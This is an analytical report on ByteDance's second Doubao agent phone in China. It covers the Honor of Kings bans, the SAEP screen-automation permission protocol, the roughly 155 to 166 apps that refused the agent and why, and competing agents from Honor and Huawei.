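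Caocao's password-free payment skips the stop at a payment page. The user still has some control over the price by choosing a type of car, but less than a payment page would give, and a passenger in a hurry may not look closely at the fare.

### Honor of Kings

On the evening of 24 September, eight days after the phone went on sale, owners began to report that Honor of Kings, Tencent's popular competitive game, threw them out when they logged in or tried to join a match. The game displayed a message that the "device environment" was abnormal, close to the wording WeChat had shown owners of the first Doubao phone. Screenshots showed one-minute bans for using "third-party assistance tools", according to the commentator 白壳 in *“全球首款AI智能体手机”玩不了《王者荣耀》* (2026).

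ByteDance apologised and said it had confirmed that the assistant had never operated Tencent's game. It denied that the AI had clicked, cheated or simulated anything in breach of the rules. The company had contacted Tencent but hadn't received a clear reply. Until it did, it advised owners to stop trying to log in on the NaviX Ultra, and to appeal to the game's customer service if they had been banned, as 每经网 reported in *豆包手机助手致歉* (2026). 快科技 dates the statement to 25 September. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報 dates it to the 27th, when most of the coverage appeared, in *豆包AI手機玩王者榮耀現異常* (2026).

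An independent test supports ByteDance's account. On 27 September, a reporter from the news outlet 新黄河 installed the game on a NaviX Ultra, logged in and played by hand. The game soon banned the reporter for using third-party tools, even though the reporter hadn't turned on the function that lets the agent operate the phone. In its account of the test, 白壳 concludes that Tencent's anti-cheating system reacts to a device's capabilities even when they haven't been used.

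That is probably right, though one reporter's experience and a number of complaints can't establish how Tencent's system works. A cheat needs software that reads the screen and produces touches, and a game may be unable to detect that such software is idle. A ban on this model of phone is less likely, because it should have stopped the reporter at login. The delay suggests a check that runs during play or examines the session afterwards.

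Tencent made no detailed public statement. Its customer service told players that many owners of the same phone had complained. It said it had passed the matter to the security team but couldn't explain how the detection worked. An unnamed source said the game's security rules had been in use for some time and that nobody had adjusted them for this phone. As with WeChat in December, both companies could be telling the truth, because existing rules can flag a new phone without anyone changing them.

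Tencent's written rules are broad enough to cover the phone. They forbid using unauthorised third-party software, plug-ins or systems with its games (吕, 2026, *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*). Tencent could argue that a player can't use the phone without Doubao Phone Assistant, because the assistant is part of the operating system. But such a rule is meant to keep matches fair, and an assistant that does nothing during a match gives its owner no advantage.

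白壳 expects that Tencent could solve the problem in the short term by adding the phone to a list of trusted devices, but cheating software might then run on a NaviX Ultra or imitate one. It would be safer for the phone to send the game proof that the agent is off during a match, but ByteDance, ZTE and Tencent would have to cooperate on this.

Neither company appears to have announced a solution to the dispute. On 14 October, Honor of Kings appeared on ByteDance's published list of apps that its agent won't operate. 吕 points out that owners can still install and open the listed apps themselves. But the listing doesn't address the original complaint about this game, because the agent hadn't been playing it. In an article that day, 吕 recalls the logouts but doesn't mention a solution.

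Owners of the first Doubao phone could start the game by hand. But on the more expensive phone, a function that some owners weren't using temporarily stopped them from playing the game, which works on almost any other Android phone.

### What caused the failures

Most of the failed requests failed because the agent lacked permission. Without it, the agent couldn't order food through Meituan, Taobao or JD.com, shop in the big marketplaces or post on Xiaohongshu. 差评 remarks that people used to mock AI phones for having nothing to advertise except ordering takeaway, and that the newest Doubao phone couldn't even do that. *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单* (2026), by 罗亦丹 of the newspaper 新京报, reports buyers' complaints that many everyday apps didn't work with the agent and that this spoiled the experience.

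A better model would have done little for these buyers. Suppose four out of ten requests involve an app that the agent may not operate, and that it completes 80% of the others. It then completes

$$0.6 \times 0.8 = 48\%$$

of everything its owner asks. Raising the model's success rate to 95% would bring the total to only 57%, while opening every app at the old success rate would bring it to 80%. The four in ten is invented, but for someone who mainly wants help with WeChat, Taobao and Meituan the true share could be higher.

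Speed was a smaller problem. 智东西 wrote that the simulated taps could be faster, though 快科技 reported that each step is quicker than on the first phone. Neither gives a time for any task, although 快科技 did test the battery, which still had 68% of its charge after five hours of heavy use. As a rough estimate based on the makers' own description, if a task of 300 steps takes 30 minutes, each step takes six seconds, much longer than a person needs to press a button. Many owners won't mind, since the agent works in the background, and no tester reported giving up on a task because it took too long.

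The AI's own clearest mistake was that it sometimes acted before 智东西's reporter had finished speaking. 快科技, by contrast, praised the assistant for waiting when a speaker paused. The assistant may well act too early more often with people who think aloud than with people who read out a prepared instruction. Acting early matters more in an agent than in a chatbot, because an agent that responds to half an instruction can take the wrong action.

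The refusal to book tickets may have come from a safety rule, and the Honor of Kings bans came from Tencent's checks on the phone, so neither is evidence that the agent did a task badly.

In *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission*, Hsiao (2026) of the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES takes the tests as a sign that the main question is no longer whether a model can drive a smartphone, but whether the apps will let it. Hsiao is right that limited access to apps held the phone back in September, but gives the model too much credit, because an agent can't make mistakes in an app it has to stay out of. Most of the successes came from Feishu, Douyin and a few connected services, which ByteDance could prepare for in advance. All of these tests appeared before 14 October, when ByteDance began to open more outside apps to the agent. Its success rate in those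 apps could easily be lower than in ByteDance's own.

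## The permission protocol and the apps that refused

When ByteDance released the consumer version on 14 September, it also published rules on which apps the agent may operate, called the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP). The first Doubao phone had no comparable rules. According to 极客公园's *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026), ByteDance alone decided what its agent could do in an app. Companies that objected had no formal way to say so and mostly blocked the agent silently through risk control, and owners couldn't tell why it worked in one app but not in another.

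SAEP lets an app's developer decide only whether to allow screen automation, in which the agent reads the screen and simulates taps. According to 证券时报's *150余款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手*, the NaviX Ultra tries MCP and A2A first and uses screen automation under SAEP as a fallback. A company can therefore refuse screen automation and still offer Doubao a service interface.

### How an app answers

A developer can answer by joining SAEP or replying to an email from ByteDance, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026). The developer can allow automation, refuse it altogether, or separately restrict screenshots, simulated input and content changes. 吕 adds that developers can set permissions by app, page and what the agent is trying to do. A shopping company could presumably let the agent search for products but block it from the refund page.

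Reports on the protocol don't mention separate settings for posting, deleting or collecting rewards. A ban on changing content would presumably cover posting and deleting. Blocking reward collection would need a rule about certain pages or purposes, although ByteDance itself had already restricted that kind of automation in December 2025.

The agent needs a screenshot to find a button and a simulated touch to press it, so a developer who bans either one stops the agent from operating the app. Only the ban on changing content would leave the phone's owner with a useful agent, one that could look up a train time or compare prices.

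That ban is also the hardest to apply, because the agent would have to work out in advance whether pressing a button changes something, which isn't always obvious. Putting a product in the basket changes the customer's account, but few shops would mind. Opening a message can change the account too, if the app then shows the sender that it has been read. Banning a whole app or page is blunter but doesn't depend on the model's judgement, which gives a cautious developer a reason to choose it.

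ByteDance's own software applies whatever the developer chooses. The developer can watch for violations, but like the banks with the M153, it can't always tell the agent's taps from the owner's, so it mostly has to trust ByteDance.

### What silence means

During ByteDance's 30-day notice period, from 14 September to 14 October, the agent operated only the phone's own apps, ByteDance's apps and outside apps that had explicitly agreed. This default changed when the period ended.

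| The developer's answer | During the notice period | After 14 October |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | The agent may operate the app, within any limits the developer sets | The same |
| Refused | The agent stays out | The agent stays out unless the developer changes the answer |
| None | The agent stays out | ByteDance gradually opens the app, depending on its risk tier |

The last row matters most because it covers every developer who ignored ByteDance's email, never received it or hadn't decided. The columnist 苏涵 writes in 娱乐资本论's *二代豆包手机，给“微信美团淘宝们”留了30天冷静期* (2026) that Doubao opens any app whose developer hasn't refused. This slightly overstates the change, because ByteDance promised to proceed in stages. But the reports don't specify how many risk tiers there are, which apps belong to each or when ByteDance will open them. A developer who hadn't answered therefore couldn't tell from the reports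 when the agent would arrive.

Developers can still refuse after the deadline. ByteDance promised to respond within three working days and to update its list of refusals every Wednesday, according to 东方财富网's *150余款应用拒绝接入！豆包手机助手还能怎么玩？* (2026). A developer that refuses on a Friday could therefore wait until the following Wednesday for a reply.

### The list of 14 October

ByteDance announced the end of the notice period under the headline "Doubao Phone Assistant will gradually open permission to operate third-party apps", which 罗亦丹 quotes in Chinese. The article ended with a list of the apps that had refused, and most newspapers led with the list.

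Reports disagreed about how many apps had refused because ByteDance changed the list during the day. *151款第三方应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手* (李, 2026), published at 11:18, listed 151 apps, 65 of them tied to Tencent. By 13:49 there were 153, according to *153款App拒绝豆包手机助手操作，阿里腾讯系占比过半* (东方财富网, 2026), and by late evening there were 155. 极客公园 also mentions two rounds of updates that day, but it gives 153 as the starting figure, so it seems to have missed the first version. Some reporters were still citing 151 in the late afternoon.

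The final version breaks down as follows, according to 中国宁波网's *腾讯、阿里、美团……155款应用拒绝了豆包手机* (2026):

| Group | Apps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and affiliates | 66 | WeChat, QQ, Tencent Meeting, Honor of Kings |
| Alibaba and affiliates | 23 | Taobao, Alipay, Amap, Qwen |
| Kuaishou and affiliates | 14 | Kuaishou, the video app that competes with Douyin |
| Meituan and affiliates | 11 | Meituan, Dianping |
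| Ezviz and affiliates | 7 | Ezviz, an app for home security cameras |
| Other apps | 34 | DeepSeek, Kimi, Pinduoduo, Xiaohongshu, WPS, several banks, the three state phone networks |

Five corporate groups account for 121 of the 155 apps, or 78%, so the number of companies that made a decision is much smaller than the number of apps. More apps may be closed than the 155 listed, because ByteDance added "including but not limited to" after the names of Tencent and Alibaba. For a phone's owner, the number matters less than which apps are on the list. As 界面新闻's *含DeepSeek、微信等，151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手* points out, most of them are near the top of the download charts, and they cover messaging, shopping, food delivery, navigation and banking.

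The refusals apply to both Doubao phones, including the older M153. That evening, Nubia announced an upgrade and six free months of Doubao membership. The new functions included better search of the phone's own data, fuller summaries of recordings, call answering that determines whether the owner needs to pick up, and quick answers about videos. Most of these don't require permission to tap in other companies' apps.

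### When Didi joined

The agent had been able to use Didi, China's best-known ride-hailing app. 苏涵 describes a September test in which a user spoke the starting point, destination and type of car, and the agent opened Didi and filled in the request for the user to confirm. The test may have taken place before ByteDance switched off outside apps for the notice period. Once Didi refused, users could no longer book a car this way.

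凤凰网科技's *豆包手机“拒绝清单”增至166款* (2026), published on 22 October, lists Didi among that week's additions to the refusal list. But 东方财富网 had already named Didi at 13:49 on 14 October, and 证券时报 named both Didi and its business version that evening.

The 22 October report seems to have treated apps that ByteDance added during 14 October, after the first morning's count of 151, as a week newer than they were. It compares the new list with that count and includes Tencent's WorkBuddy among the new apps. When the list grew from 151 to 153, the number of apps tied to Tencent and Alibaba stayed at 88, so the two additions came from elsewhere. They were probably Didi and its business version, added between late morning and early afternoon. The next update added WorkBuddy, which raised Tencent's total to 66, and one other app.

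### The list of 22 October and the bar on financial apps

By 22 October the list had 166 entries. 凤凰网科技 counted 22 additions, but at least three of them were already there by the evening of the 14th, so there were at most 19 new refusals in the first week.

The later refusals came from a wider range of businesses than the first list. They included Air China, the hotel group Huazhu, the carmaker Voyah, the job sites 58.com and Zhaopin, the fitness app Keep, the audio platform Ximalaya and the document scanner CamScanner. Few of them compete with ByteDance as directly as Tencent or Kuaishou does. Their developers may have read about the first list and realised that they had to act to keep the agent out, or they may have been slow to reply.

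ByteDance also merged the separate entries for financial apps into a single category and said it would itself restrict the agent in those apps. The category includes banks, trusts, payment services, online finance and lending. This merger explains why the total is lower than the 173 expected from adding 22 apps to 151. ByteDance must have replaced seven or eight individual entries.

Under SAEP's normal rules, a small bank's app could have been gradually opened to the agent if the bank had never answered. Since the October change, the bank doesn't need to answer to stay excluded. 凤凰网科技 suggests that the change reflects the high risk of financial services and possible concerns about regulation. ByteDance had already suspended the agent in banking and payment apps in December 2025, so the October change looks more like a clearer statement of existing policy than a new retreat.

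However, it amounts to an admission that silence isn't sufficient consent when a mistake could be expensive. The same argument applies outside finance, since a wrong tap in an app for medical appointments or door locks could do more harm than one in a small lender's app. But it isn't clear that ByteDance's category includes such apps, and whether their developers need to refuse depends on the unpublished risk tiers.

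Newspapers seem to have given little coverage to the weekly updates after 22 October, so it's unclear how many apps were refusing the agent in early December. The number could have gone down as well as up, since a developer can withdraw a refusal at any time.

### Which apps agreed

ByteDance's list covers the apps that refused. The October reports don't name any outside app that gave permission under SAEP, although 界面新闻 mentions "a small number" that the agent could operate during the notice period. The ride company Caocao is the clearest outside partner, but it connected through MCP. This shows that Caocao was willing to accept orders from Doubao through its own interface, not that it would let the agent tap through its app.

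The apps whose companies stayed silent may matter more to ByteDance than those whose companies agreed. Reporters didn't name JD.com or the travel agency Ctrip among the refusals. 证券时报 and 中国宁波网 together name 28 of the 34 apps outside the five large groups, and JD.com and Ctrip are so well known that a reporter would probably have mentioned either one if it had refused. In September, 苏涵 listed both among the apps where the agent couldn't press buttons for the user, although other testers had got it to work in them. If the two companies were silent, the new default made their apps candidates for opening, and JD.com would give the agent one major shop that ByteDance doesn't own.

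It is much less certain that ByteDance opened them. JD.com could have refused in a later week, or ByteDance could have put shopping in a high-risk tier. The agent can also lose access to an app quickly. It could operate Baidu Maps before the launch event in September, but by 14 October Baidu Maps was on the list of refusals.

### Why they refused

The companies said very little. 符小茵 (2026) points out in *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀”* that neither Tencent nor Alibaba gave a reason. The closest Tencent came to giving one is its existing rules, which forbid unauthorised automation in WeChat and unauthorised software in its games. The explanations in the press come from reporters and analysts, and they differ by type of app.

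**Account safety and privacy.** An agent in a messaging app can read private conversations or send something to the wrong person, and 吕 cites both risks as reasons for social platforms to refuse. The best reply is that the phone's owner has chosen to take these risks, and that SAEP lets a company close only the sensitive pages to the agent. WeChat could keep the agent out of chats and still let it open a mini-program to order lunch. The owner's choice is a weaker argument for letting the agent into chats, because the other people in a conversation haven't agreed to the risk.

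The companies behind the camera and smart-home apps on the list have an even better reason to be careful. Ezviz and Hikvision make security cameras, and Mijia controls Xiaomi's home devices. A screenshot from one of these apps could show the inside of someone's house, and a wrong tap could turn off an alarm. The owner can accept that risk too, but a family member in the picture may not know the agent exists.

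**Fraud and disputed orders.** Shops and delivery services have to handle payments, refunds and disputes over who is responsible for a mistake. ByteDance can answer that its agent leaves payment to the owner, and the September tests support this, but fraud also happens outside payment. Dishonest sellers can use software to place fake orders that raise a product's ranking, and scalpers can use it to buy up discounted goods. If a shop relaxed its checks for anything that behaved like the Doubao agent, these sellers and scalpers would try to make their software imitate it.

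A shop could solve much of this by offering an interface, where every request comes with an identity, and that is a good reason to prefer an interface to taps. But it can't fully explain the refusals, because according to 苏涵, in September neither Taobao nor Meituan had opened an MCP interface to Doubao.

Competitive games have the strongest case for refusing the agent, because it could make play unfair. A similar concern may explain why Meituan's refusals include two apps for its couriers. If some couriers had software that accepted the best deliveries as soon as they appeared, the others would earn less. Job sites may also worry about applicants who have an agent send hundreds of messages to employers.

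The best reply is that a company can ban these uses and still allow others, such as checking a courier's earnings for the week, which doesn't take work from anyone. But the company would then have to trust ByteDance's model to tell permitted uses from forbidden ones, and letting it check earnings has little benefit.

**Customers and advertising.** Most commentators think the apps refused mainly for commercial reasons. Chen Xiaohua, interviewed in 中国商报's *对豆包“说不” 互联网巨头争夺AI流量入口* (2026), said that the dispute was ostensibly about privacy and security but underneath was about control over how people reach internet services. If people commonly reach those services through an agent, platforms lose direct contact with their users and the power to decide what those users see. 符小茵 gives the example of someone who asks Doubao for the best-value phone. Taobao may still get the sale, but Doubao will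 have done the searching and comparing.

Ma Jihua compares the danger to what happened to telecom companies, which kept carrying the data while other companies' services took over the relationship with the customer. China's three state phone networks, which went through some of this themselves, are all on the refusal list.

### The economics of attention

The commercial argument also explains why large companies have more reason to refuse than small ones. A shopping app earns a commission on each sale and advertising money while shoppers browse. An agent brings in the commission but is worth little to advertisers.

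Suppose an app earns *m* yuan in commission on an order and *a* yuan from the advertising its customer sees while shopping. If it accepts the agent, it receives *s* orders and no useful advertising. If it refuses, some owners open the app and shop by hand, which leaves it with *r* orders. Refusing earns more when

$$r(m+a) > s\,m, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{r}{s} > \frac{m}{m+a}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that commission and advertising are each worth 5 yuan an order, and that orders placed by the agent earn only the commission. An app should then refuse the agent if it would keep more than half of the orders without it. A large app that would get 80 orders from the agent and keep 60 without it earns 600 yuan by refusing and 400 by accepting. A little-known shop that would get 20 orders from the agent and keep only 5 without it earns 50 yuan by refusing and 100 by accepting.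 People will keep opening WeChat or Taobao even if an agent can't use them, but a small shop can't count on that.

The calculation also leaves out future effects, which probably matter more to the large companies. So few people own a Doubao phone that neither choice would affect Taobao's earnings much this year, but refusing now avoids setting a precedent that a larger phone maker could use later. Zhong Xiaolei of Omdia told 证券时报 that the fight had shifted from who owns the app people open to who assigns the AI's tasks.

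Phone owners could fairly reply that they don't owe an app their attention, and many would be glad to buy a phone without scrolling past adverts. An agent that compares shops properly could also push prices down. But ByteDance isn't a neutral adviser, because its own Douyin sells products too. Guo Tianxiang, an analyst at IDC, said that month that apps belonging to Tencent and Alibaba would be hard to connect fully to a product centred on Doubao, since every company involved wants to keep the initiative. The two companies were also building their own agents.

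AI apps refused because of the same rivalry. If the Doubao agent typed its owner's questions into DeepSeek, DeepSeek would pay for the computing while Doubao kept the customer. The damage would be small in practice, because Doubao has its own models and rarely needs another company's. Kimi and DeepSeek lose little by refusing, and the owner loses little because they can still open both apps by hand.

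The list gives some support to the commercial explanation. Tencent refused the agent access to QQ Music, its map app and its reading app, and Alibaba refused it access to its video service, Youku. An agent that plays songs hardly seems dangerous enough to exclude, since SAEP would have let Tencent restrict only accounts and payments. A more innocent explanation is that one refusal for the whole group is easier to write than 66 separate assessments, and a company can make exceptions later. Still, for these apps, competition seems a better explanation than safety. For banks and competitive games, safety and fairness would be reason enough to refuse even if ByteDance had no competing business.

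### CCTV's view and the case for SAEP

In the 19 October report that 华龙网 republished, the state broadcaster's CCTV News described the refusals as a collision that was bound to happen when AI moved into real products. It said ByteDance's intention was good, but found it "somewhat idealistic" to expect companies to hand over hard-won user relationships and data to someone else's AI before agreeing on how to work together. It also said ByteDance had proposed SAEP to get itself out of trouble.

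In CCTV's coverage, Zheng Senwen, a senior engineer at the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued that SAEP could stop platforms from treating user-authorised agents as malicious cheating software. The notice period lets the parties negotiate before a conflict arises, and the standard declaration makes it easier to reach an understanding with a huge number of apps.

The risk-control argument is the least convincing. A declaration records the developer's choice for ByteDance but doesn't help the developer's servers identify which taps came from the agent. Without some signal from the phone, a company that agrees to SAEP might still log out users it had decided to admit. The benefit is clearer for a company that refuses, since the agent should stop producing suspicious taps in its app. But Honor of Kings had banned players on the new phone even though the agent wasn't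 operating the game.

The 30-day notice period gave companies time to object, and at least 155 apps had done so by the end of its last day. Without it, ByteDance might have learned of these objections only when its customers were logged out. But "negotiation" overstates what the process allowed, because the published choices let developers set limits but not propose terms, and ByteDance had decided in advance what would happen to anyone who didn't reply. The notice period also included the week-long October holiday.

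Zheng's argument about the amount of work involved is stronger. Suppose six companies make phone agents and there are 1,000 apps. A separate agreement for every pair would mean 6,000 agreements. If each app instead publishes one declaration that all six agents follow, only 1,000 declarations are needed. But this saving depends on the other agents following the same protocol. If each company writes its own, developers still have to deal with six companies separately.

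### The comparison with robots.txt

CCTV compared SAEP to robots.txt, a file that website owners use to tell search engines what not to collect. Early search engines collected pages from everywhere, and many website owners panicked. The industry then proposed the robots.txt convention, which became universal. CCTV suggested that AI agents may need a similarly long process.

A website's owner puts a file called robots.txt at a fixed address on the site, where search crawlers, the programs that collect pages, can read it. Each rule lists the parts of the site that a particular crawler, or every crawler, should avoid. If there's no file, crawlers treat the site as open. The file can't block a crawler, so the system relies on search companies choosing to respect it.

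SAEP is a close match in some ways. It lets the developer block access to everything or only to certain pages, it has treated silence as permission at least since 14 October, and it relies on the company whose software it restricts to comply.

But a crawler mostly reads pages that any visitor could see, whereas a phone agent acts inside a person's account. A crawler's error may make a search result wrong, but an agent that misreads a page may send a message or cancel a booking by mistake. It is therefore more reasonable to infer permission from silence on the web than in an app.

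The commercial incentives are also different. Websites had a reason to let search engines in, because the engines sent them readers who saw the sites' own pages and adverts. A phone agent may place an order without the user seeing the app's pages or adverts. This can still suit a small ride company that needs orders, but it suits Xiaohongshu poorly, because people go there to browse and may not order anything.

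Finally, a robots.txt file applies to all crawlers and stays under the website's control, while a SAEP answer goes to ByteDance, which applies it to its own agent and publishes the refusals. Xiaomi and Huawei have no duty to make their agents check it. So the comparison describes what SAEP might become if other companies adopted it, more than what it was in October.

### Whom the default favours

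The number of apps the agent can operate depends mostly on how the protocol treats silence, because most developers don't respond to most requests. If, out of 1,000 apps, 20 agree, 150 refuse and 830 never answer, the agent can eventually operate 20 of them if silence counts as refusal and 850 if it counts as consent, even though the companies' opinions are the same in both cases.

ByteDance benefits most from this because it gets access to many small apps without negotiating with them. Tencent and Alibaba lose very little because they have lawyers to read the announcement and can refuse access to dozens of their apps at once. The burden falls on small developers, who may not know about SAEP and have the fewest people to deal with a sudden increase in automated use. Lawyers who hold that an agent needs the platform's permission as well as the user's would be unlikely to accept an unanswered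 email as the platform's permission.

The default has a reasonable defence. If agents could use only apps whose developers had approved them, few owners would have a useful agent, and small developers would have little reason to approve one that nobody used. Some of those developers would also gain customers from the default. When Meituan refuses and a smaller delivery service does nothing, the agent can send its owner's lunch order to the smaller service. A developer who dislikes the result can opt out within days.

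Android also has an opt-in approach. Google's *AppFunctions 概览* describes a system in which developers declare particular functions, such as creating a task, in a registry built into the operating system. An agent with the right permission can find these functions and call them directly. This avoids treating a developer's silence as consent, but it again limits the agent's reach, because the agent can use the system only with apps whose developers have declared functions. The system requires Android 16 or later, and as of May 2026 its connection to Gemini, Google's own assistant, was still in a private preview with trusted testers.

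Zhou Wei, a vice-president of the phone maker Vivo, told 证券时报 that more than 90% of mainstream apps would use MCP, A2A or similar protocols, and that only the remaining small apps might need screen automation. Vivo competes with ByteDance for control of the assistant, so this outcome would suit Vivo. But the refusals are consistent with Zhou's forecast. Most of the big apps have refused to let Doubao operate their screens, and the small apps that SAEP lets it operate by default are the least likely to build an interface for agents.

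### Whether a competitor's rule can become a standard

A company's rule can become a standard if its rivals find it useful, but ByteDance's rivals have so far used SAEP mainly to refuse access. That is still some progress, because ByteDance's list now shows publicly that WeChat doesn't allow the agent, whereas Tencent's position on the M153 was hard to make out from logouts and error messages. But answering a competitor's email is very different from adopting its protocol. If Tencent, which owns 66 of the apps that refused, adopted SAEP for its own agents, it would be endorsing the principle that an agent may enter any app whose developer hasn't objected.

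ByteDance also has a conflict of interest in running the system. It decides which risk tier an app belongs to and when to open it, while competing with many of those apps. It could open a rival of Douyin early or leave a useful partner until later, and outsiders couldn't tell whether risk was the reason. Publishing the tiers would help, but handing the register of declarations to an independent body would help more. This would be especially useful if other phone makers' agents had to consult the register and every app could put its answer in a form that software can read.

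CCTV concluded that a company's initiative could become an industry standard only if all sides responded and bargained and the authorities gave guidance. The May 2026 *Implementation Opinions* had already called for better management of agents' permissions but did not choose a protocol. The industry ministry's notice of 6 November moved closer to SAEP by encouraging developers to make declarations, but it did not adopt ByteDance's rule for developers who make none.

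## Rival phone agents in China

Tencent was willing to let phone agents into WeChat on its own terms. It kept ByteDance's agent out, but since June 2026 owners of Honor phones had been able to ask YOYO, Honor's assistant, to message a WeChat contact or start a call. Tencent was preparing the same function with Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo.

### Tencent's arrangement with the phone makers

The phone makers reach WeChat through A2A. The owner gives the phone's assistant an instruction, the assistant passes it to WeChat, and WeChat carries it out and returns the result (科创板日报, *微信开放手机厂商智能体接入 AI手机迎来“最优解”？*, 2026). YOYO doesn't have to find the contact on the screen or press a button. A person in the industry told 新京报 that the assistant and WeChat communicate without a server in between (*发微信不用再点开了？*, 2026).

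Honor was the first to finish the rollout. Caixin reported on 4 June that half of Honor's active devices supported the function, and *荣耀YOYO与微信携手，A2A模式能否改写手机AI合作格局？* (王, 2026) reports that the rollout was complete by 10 June.

The function is modest. The technology outlet 爱范儿 tried it on an Honor 500 Pro for its article *微信终于要给 AI 手机开门了* (2026). YOYO could send text, start voice and video calls, and open WeChat's scanner and payment code. It couldn't send a picture or a sticker, transfer money, send a "red packet" of cash or open a public account's page. Samsung's Bixby assistant could operate WeChat by voice nine years earlier, and Apple's Siri still can. The first Doubao phone could do more than YOYO for a day and a half in December 2025.

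A2A avoids one of the better objections to Doubao, which is that an agent working from screenshots sees whatever is in the chat. To send a message, YOYO needs only a name and the words, so it doesn't need to see the friend's reply or the rest of the conversation.

Tencent's customer service said that "double authorisation" protects users' data. Chinese lawyers use the same phrase for the disputed rule that an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform. Tencent didn't explain the phrase, but the arrangement satisfies that rule because YOYO prompts the owner for consent at first use and Tencent has agreed to the connection.

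Ma Jihua, the telecom analyst, told 新京报 that an agent using A2A could act on a faulty or malicious instruction without anything showing on the screen. When an agent uses simulated taps, an owner who is watching can at least see it press the wrong button. Ma also expected trouble over who has the final say, and thought A2A would be hard to expand if each pair of companies made its own arrangement.

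ZTE was not among the five phone makers that Tencent named, and Tencent hasn't explained its choice. Commercial rivalry is the obvious guess, because ByteDance competes with Tencent for users' time and AI requests, while Honor sells phones and has no rival to WeChat.

### Honor

Honor launched its new operating system, MagicOS 11, on 15 September, one day after ByteDance released the consumer version of its assistant. Honor says its own assistant, YOYO, can now carry out tasks of more than 100 steps and choose from over 700 tools, according to 智东西's *巨头鏖战AI智能体终端，用Agent重做一遍操作系统，荣耀先交卷了* (2026). Honor also calls MagicOS 11 the first phone system with a commercial "system-level agent harness", meaning the software around a model that organises planning, tools and execution.

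YOYO can also start tasks by itself. DoNews' *MagicOS 11发布* lists 40 kinds of trigger and more than 130 actions, which owners can combine. One example in 智东西's article is a rule that closes ByteDance's video app, Douyin, after half an hour of watching.

Honor's YOYO agent reaches apps by every route that ByteDance's agent uses. Zhang Chong, who manages Honor's AI products, compared MCP and Skills (packages of instructions that teach an agent how to do a particular job) to motorways, and operating the screen to being able to drive wherever there is a road. YOYO operates the screen when neither MCP nor a Skill is available, so Honor faces the same argument about permission as ByteDance. A refusal under SAEP doesn't protect an app from YOYO, because only ByteDance's agent follows ByteDance's list.

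In one demonstration, YOYO looks up a concert in Damai, Alibaba's ticketing app, sets an alarm for five minutes before the sale, finds ten of the singer's songs and adds them to the calendar (常远, 2026, *一句话实现百步任务，荣耀走出对话框*). Damai had refused logins from the first Doubao phone even when owners tapped the screen themselves. Honor develops models with Alibaba, which may have helped YOYO get access, though it's unclear whether YOYO reached Damai through an interface or by tapping the screen.

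A writer for 智东西 had Honor's YOYO book a flight from Beijing to Dali, plan five days there and set a reminder to pack. YOYO carried out dozens of steps, and the writer only had to confirm at the end. A day later, the Doubao phone refused a similar request for tickets. This single anecdote, from an article that praises Honor in almost every paragraph, can't establish which agent is better.

Honor's success figures need some unpacking. 常远 gives YOYO's accuracy as 93% on simple tasks, 87% on complex ones and 91.8% overall. If *x* is the share of simple tasks in the test, then

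$$93x + 87(1-x) = 91.8, \quad\text{so}\quad x = 0.8$$

Four in five of the test tasks were therefore simple, assuming that the overall figure is an ordinary average. The 91.8% also measures how well YOYO understood the request. 常远 gives a separate completion rate of 90.4%. 智东西 treats the 87% as if YOYO finished nearly nine out of ten complex tasks, which skips the second stage. If the completion rate applies to tasks that YOYO had understood, the combined rate for complex tasks is

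$$0.87 \times 0.904 \approx 79\%$$

Honor's completion rate is about the same as the 80% that Nubia claims for the Doubao phone. Honor may have defined the rate differently, though, and the two companies certainly didn't use the same tasks. Xinhua cautioned in November that most of Honor's figures came from phone makers' own tests and public rankings.

Honor counts 160 million monthly users of YOYO and more than 191.7 billion "services" a month, or about 40 per user per day. People don't give a phone assistant that many tasks, so the total must consist mostly of suggestions that the phone shows without being asked, such as the collection code for a parcel. It is therefore a poor measure of how many people use YOYO as an agent.

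Honor has a large advantage in distribution. MagicOS 11 came first to the new Magic9, but Honor also opened an early-access programme for its mainstream phones right after the launch. The cheapest Magic9 cost 3,999 yuan after the government subsidy, 1,500 yuan less than the cheapest NaviX Ultra, also after the subsidy.

Honor's YOYO would form an "agent network" with Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemini and Lingxi, an agent from the state phone company China Mobile, Xinhua reported on 6 November. Honor's chief executive, Li Jian, described this as building roads instead of walls. ByteDance would have a much weaker position than it has on Nubia's phones, because YOYO would still control the phone and Doubao would be one of several agents available to it. Xinhua questioned whether the agents would actually use one another, since their companies still had to agree on interfaces, data and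 how to divide the money.

### Huawei

Huawei controls more of its phone than any other Chinese maker because it has its own operating system, HarmonyOS, which no longer runs Android apps. Developers have to write a separate version of their apps for Huawei's phones, so Huawei can ask them to add an agent interface at the same time.

Huawei showed HarmonyOS 7 to developers on 12 June, when its executive Yu Chengdong said that HarmonyOS would be the first operating system rebuilt for AI (中关村在线's *华为HDC 2026* (2026)). 爱范儿's *HDC 2026 深度解构* (2026) describes a demonstration of Huawei's assistant, Xiaoyi, in which the phone's owner wants to arrive 20 minutes early for an afternoon meeting. Xiaoyi finds the time and place in the calendar, checks the traffic to work out when to leave, books a car and sets a reminder.

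Huawei released the system on 7 September, a week before ByteDance's launch. Xiaoyi can use more than 2,100 system functions, 2,000 agents built for HarmonyOS and 500 Skills from partners, according to 看点时报's promotional text *鸿蒙7智能体验大不一样，华为小艺“长”进系统，越用越懂你* (2026). With the owner's permission, it can also use over 200 kinds of data from the phone, such as habits and appointments.

An earlier Huawei feature read the screen and simulated taps, much as Doubao does. Huawei's assistant, Xiaoyi, now reaches apps through A2A and Skills. *告别读屏「外挂」与按次烧算力，把 AI 塞进操作系统之后发生了什么？* (爱范儿, 1 December 2026) gives two examples. The hiking app 两步路 recommends routes in conversation and can work with the calendar, a map and a ride service. Taobao's delivery service hands the order back to the phone's owner to confirm before payment. ByteDance offers the same safeguard, but Taobao had refused its agent seven weeks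 earlier.

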